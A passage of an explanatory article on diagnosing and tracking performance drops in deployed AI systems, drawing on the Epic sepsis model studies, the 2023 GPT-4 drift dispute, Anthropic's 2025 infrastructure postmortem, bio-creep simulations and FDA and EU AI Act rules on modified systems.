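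The usual measure for such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one who doesn't. Random guessing gives 0.5. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

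The drop from Epic's 0.76–0.83 to Michigan's 0.63 is a loss of 17–24% when measured from zero. Measured from 0.5, the score for guessing, the loss is at least half, because Epic's range is 0.26 to 0.33 above guessing and Michigan's figure is 0.13 above. At the alarm level the researchers studied, the model raised an alarm in 18% of hospital stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It also added little to what doctors were already doing, since it identified only 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, who had not received antibiotics in time.

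Epic and Michigan tested the model on different patients and by different rules, so these numbers don't show that it got worse between the two tests. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Michigan's definition was closer to the one public health authorities use, and the team removed scores that came after a clinician had acted.

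The timing rule could make a large difference because the first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Once a doctor has ordered antibiotics for suspected sepsis, predicting sepsis is fairly easy but of little use to the doctor. Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. Michigan's figure is still the better guide for hospitals, because they buy the tool to learn about sepsis before their doctors notice it.

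*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* tested another model within a single health system and found that its measured performance varied substantially with the definition of sepsis, which supports the idea that definitions alone can change such a score.

The mix of patients also affects how well a model does. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, with more than 800,000 patient encounters, in which Epic's model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. Michigan's low figure is in line with the pooled result in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, which combined three studies,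 including the one of nine hospitals, and found an AUC of 0.65. The individual results varied so much that this average is a poor predictor of how the model will do at any one hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that addressed earlier concerns about its method and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They kept the old version running silently so they could compare both versions on the same patients, using the same definition. The new version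 scored higher at every site, with scores between 0.82 and 0.92, while the old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84. This is much stronger evidence of improvement than comparing 0.82 with the 0.63 from 2021.

Even this study has limitations. The new model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time, which removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The new model's alarms may also have influenced which patients received tests and antibiotics, and therefore which patients counted as having sepsis, although the sepsis rate stayed similar to earlier years.

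The counting method also changed the result. When the researchers counted each hospital visit once, the new model scored 0.90 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. When they counted every 15-minute prediction and checked whether sepsis followed at any point in the stay, it scored 0.76. A hospital that used the first figure as its baseline and later measured the second would see a drop of 0.14 even if the model hadn't changed.

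More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues advise hospitals to test the new one on their own patients, partly because the right alarm threshold varies so much from place to place. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold score of 37 at Emory and 14 at Michigan. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more of its patients with sepsis.

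## Finding the cause of a drop after release

The hospitals that ran both versions of Epic's sepsis model on the same patients could tell whether a higher score came from a better model or from easier cases. A company whose AI system scores lower after release needs the same kind of comparison to find the cause.

Suppose the retailer moves its refund agent to a new model in July. In September it draws 400 fresh requests from the summer's conversations, and the agent handles 84.8% of them correctly, down 8.6 points from the usage-weighted score of 93.4% in March. Bringing back the old model at once, as some managers want, would help only if the new model caused the drop. The retailer should first check whether the drop came from chance, a changed grader or changed requests.

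In *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, Wang (2026) proposes a similar sequence for banks, which use statistical models to predict who will repay a loan. When a model gets worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones, the bank first checks whether chance could explain the drop. It then checks whether it is lending through different products or channels, and then whether the applicants within each product have changed. The bank attributes only the remaining drop to the model, and it stops investigating as soon as the unexplained part is within its limit. Wang tested the method on simulated data, so there is no evidence yet that it improves decisions in real banks. The method also has no step for checking the grader, but banks need that step less than the retailer does because they have records of whether borrowers repaid.

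### Ruling out chance

With 400 cases each time, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 2 points. The fall is four times that, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Wang's rule is stricter than the retailer's alarm because it confirms a breach only if the whole 95% range for the fall lies beyond the limit. Here that range is about 4.5 to 12.7 points, well above the retailer's limit of 1.25. The strict rule suits a bank that may have to rebuild its model, but the retailer should look into borderline falls too.

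The scores for single tasks are less certain. The agent handled 70% of 60 disputes correctly in March and 60% of 120 disputes in September. The standard error of that difference is 7.4 points, and an unchanged agent would show a gap at least as large about 18% of the time. The retailer can therefore be sure that its service has got worse, but it doesn't know whether the new model is worse at disputes.

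### Checking the grader

To check the grader, the retailer has it score the responses saved in March. The responses haven't changed, so any difference in the score must come from the grader. If the grader is an AI model, some marks will change by chance, so the retailer should score the responses twice to see how many.

Two reasonable graders can differ by far more than 8.6 points. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared automated tests of AI-written code with the judgement of the software's maintainers. The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average about 24 points below the automated score, after METR scaled both so that the human-written reference solutions score 100%. If a firm replaced automated tests with expert reviewers between two measurements, its coding agent's score could fall sharply even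 if the agent had not changed.

A new answer key can also lower a score. In *Same Output, Different Gold*, Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) studied a six-language benchmark for finding personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in customer-service texts. They scored two fixed sets of answers against two keys, one delivered with the benchmark and one that expert reviewers had made from scratch for a sample of the texts. The first set scored 91.62 against the delivered key and 86.67 against the experts' key, a drop of 4.95 points. In Hindi, it dropped 7.55 points. The second set lost only 2.00 points, so the first set's lead of 2.83 points disappeared.

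The cause was a default in the software that built the delivered key. Two people had labelled nearly every text. When they disagreed and nobody adjudicated, the software kept the first person's labels 98.7% of the time. Kulshreshtha and colleagues scored these same two people's labels as the answers, so the key was partly a copy of one person's answers. The effect on a model's answers could be larger or smaller than the effect here.

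The retailer can use the same method if its policy team rewrites the answer key in August. It scores the March and September responses with both keys and checks how large the drop is under each. If the policy itself has changed, for example because the company shortened the return window from 30 days to 14, the new key gives the right score for September, and the old key is useful only for finding the cause of the drop.

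### Faults in the test software

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found a fault of this kind while auditing *τ-bench*, Sierra's set of customer-service tasks. To judge a conversation, the benchmark's scoring function resets the order database, carries out the correct actions and records the result, but it never restores the database. This is harmless in the benchmark's own program, which doesn't read the database again. But Chen's program scored each conversation a second time after it had ended, when the database already contained the correct solution, so even an agent that only said goodbye could pass the database check.

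The recorded success rate over 4,320 conversations was 94.3%, but the corrected rate was 65.5%. The four agents lost between 24 and 34 percentage points each, and the one with the highest recorded score dropped to third. If a team had repaired this fault between March and September, its unchanged agents would have appeared to lose 29 points. Chen recommends scoring the same finished conversation twice and requiring the same verdict. Running an agent that does nothing is also a useful check, because it should fail.

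Simulated customers also affect the measurement. In the retail tasks, one agent stalled and sent a run of nearly empty replies in 6.5% of conversations when the simulated customer wrote in English and 13.2% when the customer wrote in Chinese. In the airline tasks, the rate was higher in English (9.7%) than in Chinese (4.3%). Only one agent stalled often enough to measure, so the result is weak evidence about other models. It does show that the retailer couldn't use a figure from another kind of task to correct for a change in its simulated customers' language.

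### Running both versions on both sets of requests

If neither chance nor the grader explains the fall, the retailer can run the old and new versions of the agent on both March's and September's requests. Suppose both versions score 98% on order status and 92% on ordinary returns in either month, but on disputes the old version scores 70% and the new one 60%. Suppose also that disputes have grown from 10% to 30% of requests, and order status has shrunk from 60% to 40%.

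| | Old mix | New mix | Effect of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 93.4 | 87.8 | −5.6 |
| New version | 92.4 | 84.8 | −7.6 |
| Effect of the version | −1.0 | −3.0 | |

The score for the old version on the new mix, for example, is 0.4 × 98 + 0.3 × 92 + 0.3 × 70 = 87.8. Even if the retailer had kept the old model, its score would have fallen by 5.6 points because more customers now ask the agent to do its hardest task.

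The new version is 10 points worse on disputes and equally good at everything else, so it lowers the total by 10 points times the share of disputes. That is 1.0 point when disputes are 10% of use and 3.0 points when they are 30%. Both figures are correct, and they differ by 2.0 points because the new version is 10 points worse on the extra 20% of requests that are now disputes. Those 2.0 points are lost only when both changes happen together. The fall therefore consists of 5.6 points from the change in mix alone, 1.0 from the new version alone and 2.0 from the combination.

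A manager deciding whether to bring back the old model needs the 3.0-point figure, because that is what the retailer would gain today. At the $150 per wrongly handled dispute assumed earlier, the new model costs an extra $4,500 per 1,000 requests. The 1.0-point figure is fairer for judging the July decision if nobody could have foreseen the rise in disputes. Wang's method always uses the current mix, so it would give 3.0 points.

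Averaging the two figures and reporting 2.0 can be misleading, as Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) show in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* They studied a standard method for explaining a difference between two groups, such as the death rates of two hospitals. The method splits the difference into a part due to the patients and a part due to everything else, and the analyst has to choose one group as the reference. They applied it to deaths among men and women in intensive care, using 139 subsets of the same records. With a simple linear model, changing the reference reversed the sign of at least one part in 27 subsets, though the reversal was statistically significant at the 5% level in only 2. With the most complex model, there were 76 reversals, 19 of them significant.

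The refund agent could show a reversal too. Suppose the new version also improved on order status, from 98% to 100%. It would then score 0.2 points higher than the old version on the March mix and 2.2 points lower on the September mix. The average, a loss of 1.0 points, would hide this reversal. Quintero and colleagues advise analysts always to report both directions.

Running both versions on the same requests also makes it easier to tell whether the drop on disputes is due to chance. Suppose that, of the 180 disputes from March and September, the new version gets 30 wrong that the old version got right, and 12 right that the old version got wrong. The difference is still 10 points, but chance would now produce a split at least this uneven only about 0.8% of the time.

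### Harder requests and new kinds of request

September's disputes may also be harder than March's, in which case the old version would score lower on them too. If the old version scored 70% on March's disputes and 64% on September's, and the new version scored 60% on September's, harder disputes would account for 6 points of the 10-point drop and the new model for 4. Comparing the new version's September score with the old version's March score would wrongly attribute the whole drop to the new model.

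Some requests have no counterpart in March, such as those about the loyalty scheme that started in May. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) deals with this problem for models that predict an outcome, such as employment, from a person's details. It compares the old and new conditions on the kinds of input that occur in both, and attributes the rest of the drop to changed inputs. The retailer can likewise leave loyalty requests out of the comparison and score them separately.

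The agent can affect the mix. If the new model gives confusing answers about ordinary returns, some customers will come back angry and open a dispute. Part of the 5.6 points would then be the agent's fault, although anyone going by the four scores would attribute it to the customers. Someone should read a sample of the new disputes to find out how they began.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers

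In the summer of 2023, many users believed that OpenAI's GPT-4 had got worse since its release in March. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, seemed to confirm this. They asked OpenAI's dated March and June versions of the model whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version answered 97.6% correctly and the June version 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported.

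Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that all 500 numbers were prime. On such a test, a model can score 100% by always answering "prime" or zero by always answering "composite", without doing any mathematics. Kapoor and Narayanan then tested 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. In most cases the models listed possible divisors at most, without checking them. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that the model's default answer had changed and that the original paper contained no evidence of lost capability.

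Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added 500 composite numbers to the 500 primes in their test. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, which is about what guessing would score. Kapoor and Narayanan had got a different result for the March version, largely because they chose different composites. They had excluded numbers with a factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. The revised test included these numbers, and the March version seems to have correctly labelled many of them as composite.

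If the scores on primes stayed as they were in the original test, the scores on composites follow from the totals. They were about 70% in March and almost 100% in June. The measured change then depends on the mix of numbers:

| Share of primes in the test | March version | June version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (original test) | 97.6% | 2.4% | −95.2 points |
| 50% (revised test) | 84.0% | 51.1% | −32.9 points |
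| 11% (all numbers from 1,000 to 20,000) | about 73% | about 89% | +16 points |
| 0% | about 70% | almost 100% | +29 points |

The June version would score best on the last two mixes because it calls nearly every number composite, so its high scores there would measure mathematical ability as poorly as the March version's 97.6% on primes. Kapoor and Narayanan were right that the original collapse came mostly from the choice of numbers, but the revised test suggests that the March version could do something on easy composites that the June version did not do given the same prompt.

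The drop doesn't establish whether the June version had lost the ability. Part of the change was that this version often ignored the instruction to think step by step, as Kapoor and Narayanan also observed. On another number puzzle, that instruction had raised the March version's accuracy from 27.0% to 83.6%, but the June version's only from 32.0% to 35.2%. A different prompt might have brought the ability back.

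The programming results depended on the grading rule. The researchers tested GPT-4 on 50 easy problems and first counted only answers that ran exactly as written. The score fell from 52% to 10% under that rule because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When the researchers removed everything that wasn't code before grading both versions, the score rose from 52% to 70%. The June version wrote better programs but was worse at following the instruction to give only code.

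Both sides agreed that behaviour had changed. GPT-4 answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, and its response rate on an opinion survey fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. Chance can't explain changes of this size. With GPT-3.5, an older model, 27% of the survey answers differed between the March and June versions, while running the same version twice changed only 2.8% to 7.0% of them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) still held in October that there was no evidence of lost capability, but that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same results.

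A change in behaviour can do as much damage as a loss of ability to a company whose software is built on the model. When asked to answer yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, mainly because it had started to capitalise the first letter. A refund system that searched for the exact text "[yes]" would therefore have missed "[Yes]".

### Three faults on Anthropic's servers

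Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the computers and software that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025.

On 5 August, Anthropic's system began sending some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread its traffic increased the misrouting, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some users were affected much more than others, because once one of their requests had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go to the same server.

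The second fault, a wrong setting on some servers, began on 25 August. It occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. It lasted until 28 August for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and until 2 September for Sonnet 4. The third fault was in a compiler, a program that translates code for particular chips, and could remove the most likely next word fragment from the model's choices. An earlier workaround had hidden this fault until late August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic confirmed the fault for Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. It does not say what share of requests the second and third faults affected.

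Before releasing changes, the company ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers do spot checks, and tried the changes on small groups. Its evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. It had also relied too much on evaluations whose scores varied a lot by chance. The faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made the reports look like random decline. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

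The retailer's test would have had little chance of catching the first fault. About 3 of its 400 requests (0.8%) would have reached the wrong servers. Even if the agent had failed all three as a result, the score would have dropped by only 0.8 points, below the alarm threshold of 1.25. In the worst hour about 64 requests would have been affected, but a test every three months would almost certainly miss that hour. Customers whose whole conversation got stuck on a bad server would notice immediately. The retailer should therefore check for clusters of failures by customer and by time, as well as tracking the average.

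Sending the same requests by different routes is more useful than comparing old and new versions of the model. That comparison would not have found these faults either, because the model was the same. Misrouted traffic for Sonnet 4 peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so a large enough difference in results between platforms would have suggested a fault in the servers. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working set-ups from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users. These measures did not prevent the Claude Code problems of spring 2026, which came from the program around the model.

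### When the old version is gone

The four-way comparison requires a working copy of the old version, which the retailer may not have. In 2023, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, OpenAI kept its dated versions available for only a few months.

If the March model is no longer available, the retailer can still estimate the missing 87.8 by weighting March's separate scores by September's mix. This assumes that September's disputes are no harder than March's. As a rough check, the retailer can run the new version on both sets of disputes. Similar scores would support the assumption.

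The retailer can still run the March test cases on the new version because their order records and date are frozen. The new version might score 92.4 on them after weighting. Comparing each result with the one saved in March gives a paired measure of the new version's effect on the old mix.

Saved responses let the retailer check the grader, and saved actions can let it rescore the agent without running it again. Chen could not repeat the faulty conversations because the provider offered no fixed model versions. To correct the scores, Chen instead repeated each agent's recorded tool calls on a clean copy of the database and graded the result. All 33,402 tool responses matched the originals exactly, strong evidence that the reconstruction was faithful. The retailer can do the same if it has kept both the agent's tool calls and the frozen order records. This shows what the old agent did in March,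 but not what it would have done with September's requests.

A second system that never changes can help show whether the agent caused a drop. The retailer could keep an open-weight model on its own computer, with the same software and instructions, and test it alongside the agent from March onwards. Its score on the March cases should vary only by chance, so a clear fall would mean that the grader or the test environment had changed. Its score on new requests shows how much harder they have become for that system. If that score falls from 85% to 80% while the agent's falls by 8.6 points, the retailer might attribute the other 3.6 points to the new version of the agent.

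That subtraction assumes that the changed requests would lower both systems' scores equally, which is often wrong. If disputes replaced order-status requests, a fixed model that was already poor at order status would lose less than the agent, and the retailer would attribute too much of the drop to the new version. Comparing the two systems task by task reduces this problem. The retailer's old web form, which refuses every disputed claim, is an even simpler check. Because its answer never changes, a drop in its score on disputes from 67% to 50% means that customers are bringing a different kind of dispute.

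Outside trackers can help date a change. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes a tracker that runs Claude Code daily on selected programming tasks and tests for statistically significant declines. Its operators say they have no ties to the model developers. They always use the latest release of Claude Code, so a decline could come from the program or the model, but its date narrows the search to what changed that day. If the retailer's agent uses the same model and gets worse in the same week, the provider becomes the most likely cause. A tracker that shows no decline is weaker evidence that the provider is not the cause, because programming tasks may not trigger the fault that affects refunds.

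## When to keep a baseline and when to replace it

Once the retailer knows what caused September's drop, it has to decide whether to compare its next update with the March baseline or with the agent customers have now. The choice makes little difference for one update, but over many updates it can determine whether anyone notices a decline.

### Fixed and reset baselines

A non-inferiority margin is the largest drop below a reference score that still counts as no worse. Suppose the retailer sets a margin of two points, the original agent scores 92%, and each of the next ten updates lowers the score by 1.5 points. If the retailer resets the baseline after each update, it compares every version with the one before it. Each drop is within the margin, so all ten updates can pass, and the agent ends at 77%, 15 points below the original. The second update would fail against a fixed baseline, because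 its score of 89% is three points below the original 92%.

A fixed baseline can miss a decline in quality once the agent has improved. If one update raises the score to 97% and the next lowers it to 91%, the second update still passes because 91% is within two points of the original baseline. A baseline reset to 97% after the first update would catch this six-point drop in the quality customers receive.

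The retailer can require each update to pass both comparisons. That prevents the slide to 77% and the sudden fall from 97% to 91%, but it still allows a slow fall from 97% through 95.5%, 94% and 92.5% to 91%. To prevent the slow fall too, the retailer has to compare each update with the best version it has released. The update to 95.5% would then pass and the one to 94% would fail.

The retailer sees only measured scores. Suppose an update really lowers the score by 1.5 points, and on a typical run of the 400 cases 13 get worse and 7 get better. If the retailer accepts any measured loss of up to two points, this update passes about 70% of the time. Drug trials use a stricter method, in which a new treatment passes only if the whole margin of error lies within the non-inferiority margin. The update would pass only about one time in nine under that method. But an update exactly as good as the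 old version, with ten cases changing in each direction, would fail nearly half the time. Only a larger test reduces both the risk of passing a bad update and the risk of failing a good one.

### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug researchers use the term "bio-creep" for the gradual decline that can follow when each new drug only has to be non-inferior to the last one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem in medical software, which companies can update much faster than drugs.

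They simulated programs that decide whether a patient has a disease. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients that a program identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears. An update was acceptable relative to an earlier version if it was at most five points worse on each measure and better on at least one. The researchers compared three main rules for approving updates:

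- Under the "Baseline" rule, an update must be acceptable relative to the initial version.
- Under the "Reset" rule, it must be acceptable relative to the latest approved version.
- Under the "BAC" rule, it must be acceptable relative to every version approved so far.

BAC stands for "bad approval count". A company that tests many bad updates will see some pass by luck, so this rule also has an error budget. Over any window of 15 time steps, the expected number of bad approvals must not exceed 0.2. Each new series of tests uses part of the budget until the tests fall outside the window. A fourth rule, which enlarges the budget whenever an update proves clearly better, gave similar results.

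Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times. In the first, which had 200 time steps, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. Each update was acceptable compared with the previous version, but because the measure that got worse alternated, every two updates lowered both measures. In the second simulation, the proposed updates improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. In the third, the manufacturer kept retraining the same kind of model on a growing set of patients.

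| Rule | Slowly worsening updates, final version | Updates that improve, then alternate, final version | Retraining on more data, average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.7 / 78.8 | 69.7 / 69.7 | 68.8 / 57.4 |
| Compare with the initial version | 77.8 / 77.9 | 74.9 / 74.9 | 88.4 / 84.5 |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.9 / 71.5 | 80.1 / 80.1 | 87.9 / 84.0 |
| Compare with all approved versions | 78.1 / 77.8 | 79.9 / 79.9 | 85.8 / 82.5 |
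| Approve every update | no better than guessing | 71.2 / 71.1 | 92.8 / 92.2 |

When the updates slowly got worse, comparing each one only with the latest version let through nearly nine updates on average, and specificity and sensitivity each fell by about seven percentage points. Comparing each update with all approved versions let through about one, and the loss was about one point.

The second simulation shows the weakness of comparing updates with the initial version. The original program was poor, so once updates had improved on it, performance could drop sharply and still stay above the required level. The manufacturer released about 42 updates under this rule, and the final version was five points worse on both measures than under the other two rules.

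The stricter rule, which compares each update with all approved versions, also delays or blocks useful updates. In the third simulation, it allowed only about two updates, compared with 38 under automatic approval, where the manufacturer released everything. Final accuracy was about 95% under every rule that allowed updates, but average sensitivity over the run was 82.5% under the strict rule and 92.2% with automatic approval. The strict rule would therefore have missed about ten more of every 100 sick patients while better versions were delayed. In a further simulation, where each proposed update improved both measures by four points, average sensitivity was 79.0% with automatic approval, 77.1% when comparing with the latest version and 75.3% when comparing with all of them.

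Feng and colleagues conclude that their rules control bio-creep without a large loss of useful updates. That is fair when the alternative is comparing with the latest version, since the difference is only about two points. The conclusion is less convincing for a manufacturer whose updates are nearly always improvements, although it can't know that this will continue. The researchers also designed the declining updates to get past weak rules, so the study shows how bio-creep can happen but not how often.

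### When the population changes

The main simulations assume that the patients and the source of the data stay the same, but Feng and colleagues also tested changing conditions. The strict rule still worked when all versions became better or worse together. It failed when the ranking of the versions kept changing, because a bad update could look good for a while. In that case, average specificity was 68.7%, compared with 71.1% for never updating. The retailer could make the same mistake by approving an update in January because it handles unwanted Christmas presents well, even though it is worse at everything customers ask about in June.

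*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) relaxes the assumption by letting patients change over time, but only gradually enough that no version's average error jumps by more than a set amount from one step to the next. The method starts with a range of approval strategies, from cautious to eager, and gives more weight to those that have worked well on recent data. The program can also abstain from making a prediction and take a fixed penalty instead.

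If δ is the cost of abstaining and ε the non-inferiority margin, the method guarantees that

average loss ≤ δ + ε

Suppose the retailer considers handing a case to a human colleague as bad as a 10% chance of an error, and sets a margin of two percentage points. The average loss from errors and handovers would then be at most 12%. In Feng's simulations and tests on real data, the method abstained more when performance dropped often and approved good updates quickly when conditions were stable.

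The user has to choose the limit on how fast conditions change, and the guarantee depends on that choice. The guarantee also requires correct answers for a fresh sample at every step, which can be expensive. It covers only the average over the whole period, so one month could still be bad. In the earlier study, Feng and colleagues suggested a simpler safeguard, in which human experts review the system thoroughly every couple of years and an automatic rule handles the updates in between.

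### When a new baseline is justified

Some changes make part of the old baseline irrelevant:

| What has changed | Example | What the retailer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The agent starts advising customers on what to buy | Set a separate baseline for advice |
| Users | The retailer opens a shop in Germany | Add cases in German and score them separately |
| Tools | The agent can now change delivery addresses | Add cases with the new tool, including attempts at theft |
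| Law | A new law gives customers longer to return goods | Replace the cases whose correct answer has changed |
| Test | The agent gets 398 of the 400 cases right | Write harder cases, and keep the old ones as a quick check |

In each example, most of the old cases remain useful. A German shop doesn't change the right answer to a refund request in English, so the retailer can still compare results on those cases with the results from March. A change in the usage mix doesn't require a new baseline either, because the retailer can reweight the separate scores to match the new mix.

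A new model is a poor reason to replace a baseline, because the baseline is there to detect the effect of such changes. A disappointing score is an even worse reason. Suppose an agent's score falls from 92% to 88%, and a manager makes 88% the new baseline because "the product has changed". If the agent scores 87% a year later, the annual report will show a loss of one point instead of five.

Companies may have commercial reasons to keep changing the baseline. Feng and colleagues note that manufacturers have made changes that didn't benefit patients, partly because rivals find it hard to compare their products with one that keeps changing. The retailer can protect itself by writing down in March which changes would justify a new baseline. Someone whose performance isn't judged by the score should approve any replacement, and the old score should stay in the record next to the reason for the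 change.

### Overlapping the old and new baselines

When the retailer replaces its test, it should run the old and new tests on the same version of the agent. If it changes the agent and the test at the same moment, it can't tell their effects apart. Suppose the overlap gives these results:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 92% | |
| Current agent | 88% | 80% |
| Next version | | 83% |

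The current agent scores four points below the original on the old test, and the next version scores three points above the current agent on the new test, so the next version is about one point below the original. If the current agent had not been run on both tests, someone might compare the next version's 83% on the new test with the original's 92% on the old one and report a fall of nine points. Or they might start the record at the current agent's 80% on the new test and report only the rise of three.

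This calculation assumes that a point on the new test is worth the same as a point on the old one, which is doubtful if the new cases are harder or cover different tasks. If the original agent still runs, the retailer can check by testing it on the new cases. A score of 85% would mean the next version is two points below the original on that test. If the old test shows an improvement and the new one a decline, the retailer should keep separate records until it understands why the results differ.

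Each link in such a chain also adds uncertainty. If every comparison uses different cases and has a standard error of 1.4 points, a chain of ten has a standard error of 1.4 × √10, or about 4.4 points. The margin of error is almost nine points, too wide to detect most declines. Comparing the first and latest versions directly on the same cases avoids accumulating this error. The retailer should keep the original cases that still have valid answers and run them at least once a year, even after a newer test becomes the main one.

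### US rules for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) historically approved only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after approval, and reviewed later changes separately. Feng and colleagues objected that this removes a main advantage of machine learning, its ability to improve as data accumulates. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting manufacturers submit a list of planned changes together with a protocol for keeping the device safe and effective. Once the FDA approved both, the manufacturer could make those changes without another review. The proposal didn't specify how the protocol should decide which updates to accept, and the bio-creep study addressed that question.

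Congress put a similar arrangement into law in December 2022 as the "predetermined change control plan", and the FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. A manufacturer can get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The law requires the manufacturer to compare the new device with the version the FDA cleared or approved, not a version changed later under a plan. This prevents bio-creep from one device to the next. For updates to a single device, protection against bio-creep depends on the reference and margin in the manufacturer's own protocol.

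A change control plan also covers only changes that the manufacturer makes. Feng points out that even a locked algorithm can get worse when patients or clinical practice change. The FDA's *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World* (2025) asked the public how to measure AI devices in use and how to detect and manage drift, including changes in a device's inputs and outputs.

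In *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the law firm Covington interprets the request as suggesting that continuous, systematic monitoring is becoming more relevant. But the FDA wrote that its request does not communicate proposed or final regulatory expectations, so manufacturers get no required baseline or threshold for a drop in performance from it.

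### European rules on modified systems

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the law's requirements, before it goes on the market. It needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The first assessment remains the reference until such a change. The new assessment checks the system against the law's requirements, so a modified system could pass and still be worse than the old one.

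In one of several hypothetical cases in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), an employer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. It then starts using the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. If the first assessment didn't anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification.

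Other changes are harder to classify. The employer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the score needed for the shortlist. The supplier might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. Any of these could change how the tool treats different groups of applicants, even if the employer considers it routine maintenance.

Schnurr observes that the first assessment gives providers a strategic choice. A provider that describes many possible changes in advance will need fewer new assessments later. The FDA's 2019 proposal created the same incentive, and Feng and colleagues expected companies to list as many planned changes as the agency would allow. Such a list restricts the kinds of change a company can make, but it prevents a gradual decline only if it also limits the total loss in performance relative to the original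 system.

A system can also get worse even if its provider changes nothing. In another of Schnurr's cases, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate each patient's surgical risk and a second to monitor patients after the operation. The second system uses the risk estimate to decide how easily to raise an alarm. The first provider improves its estimates for elderly patients under a plan declared in advance. The second system now receives inputs unlike those its provider tested it on, and may miss patients who are getting worse. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification, so the hospital needs a baseline for the two working together.

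General-purpose systems usually have no first assessment to use as a reference. If personnel staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs, it is unclear whether they have changed its purpose to a high-risk one. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems, with all of a provider's duties. The paper's series received support or input from companies with an interest in a narrow rule, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, but the concern about ordinary users is reasonable.

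These rules do not yet bind providers of high-risk systems, because the 2026 amendments postponed their duties. According to Legal 500, most systems already on the market when the rules take effect will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. A provider could therefore avoid the rules by leaving an old system alone, even when an update would improve it.

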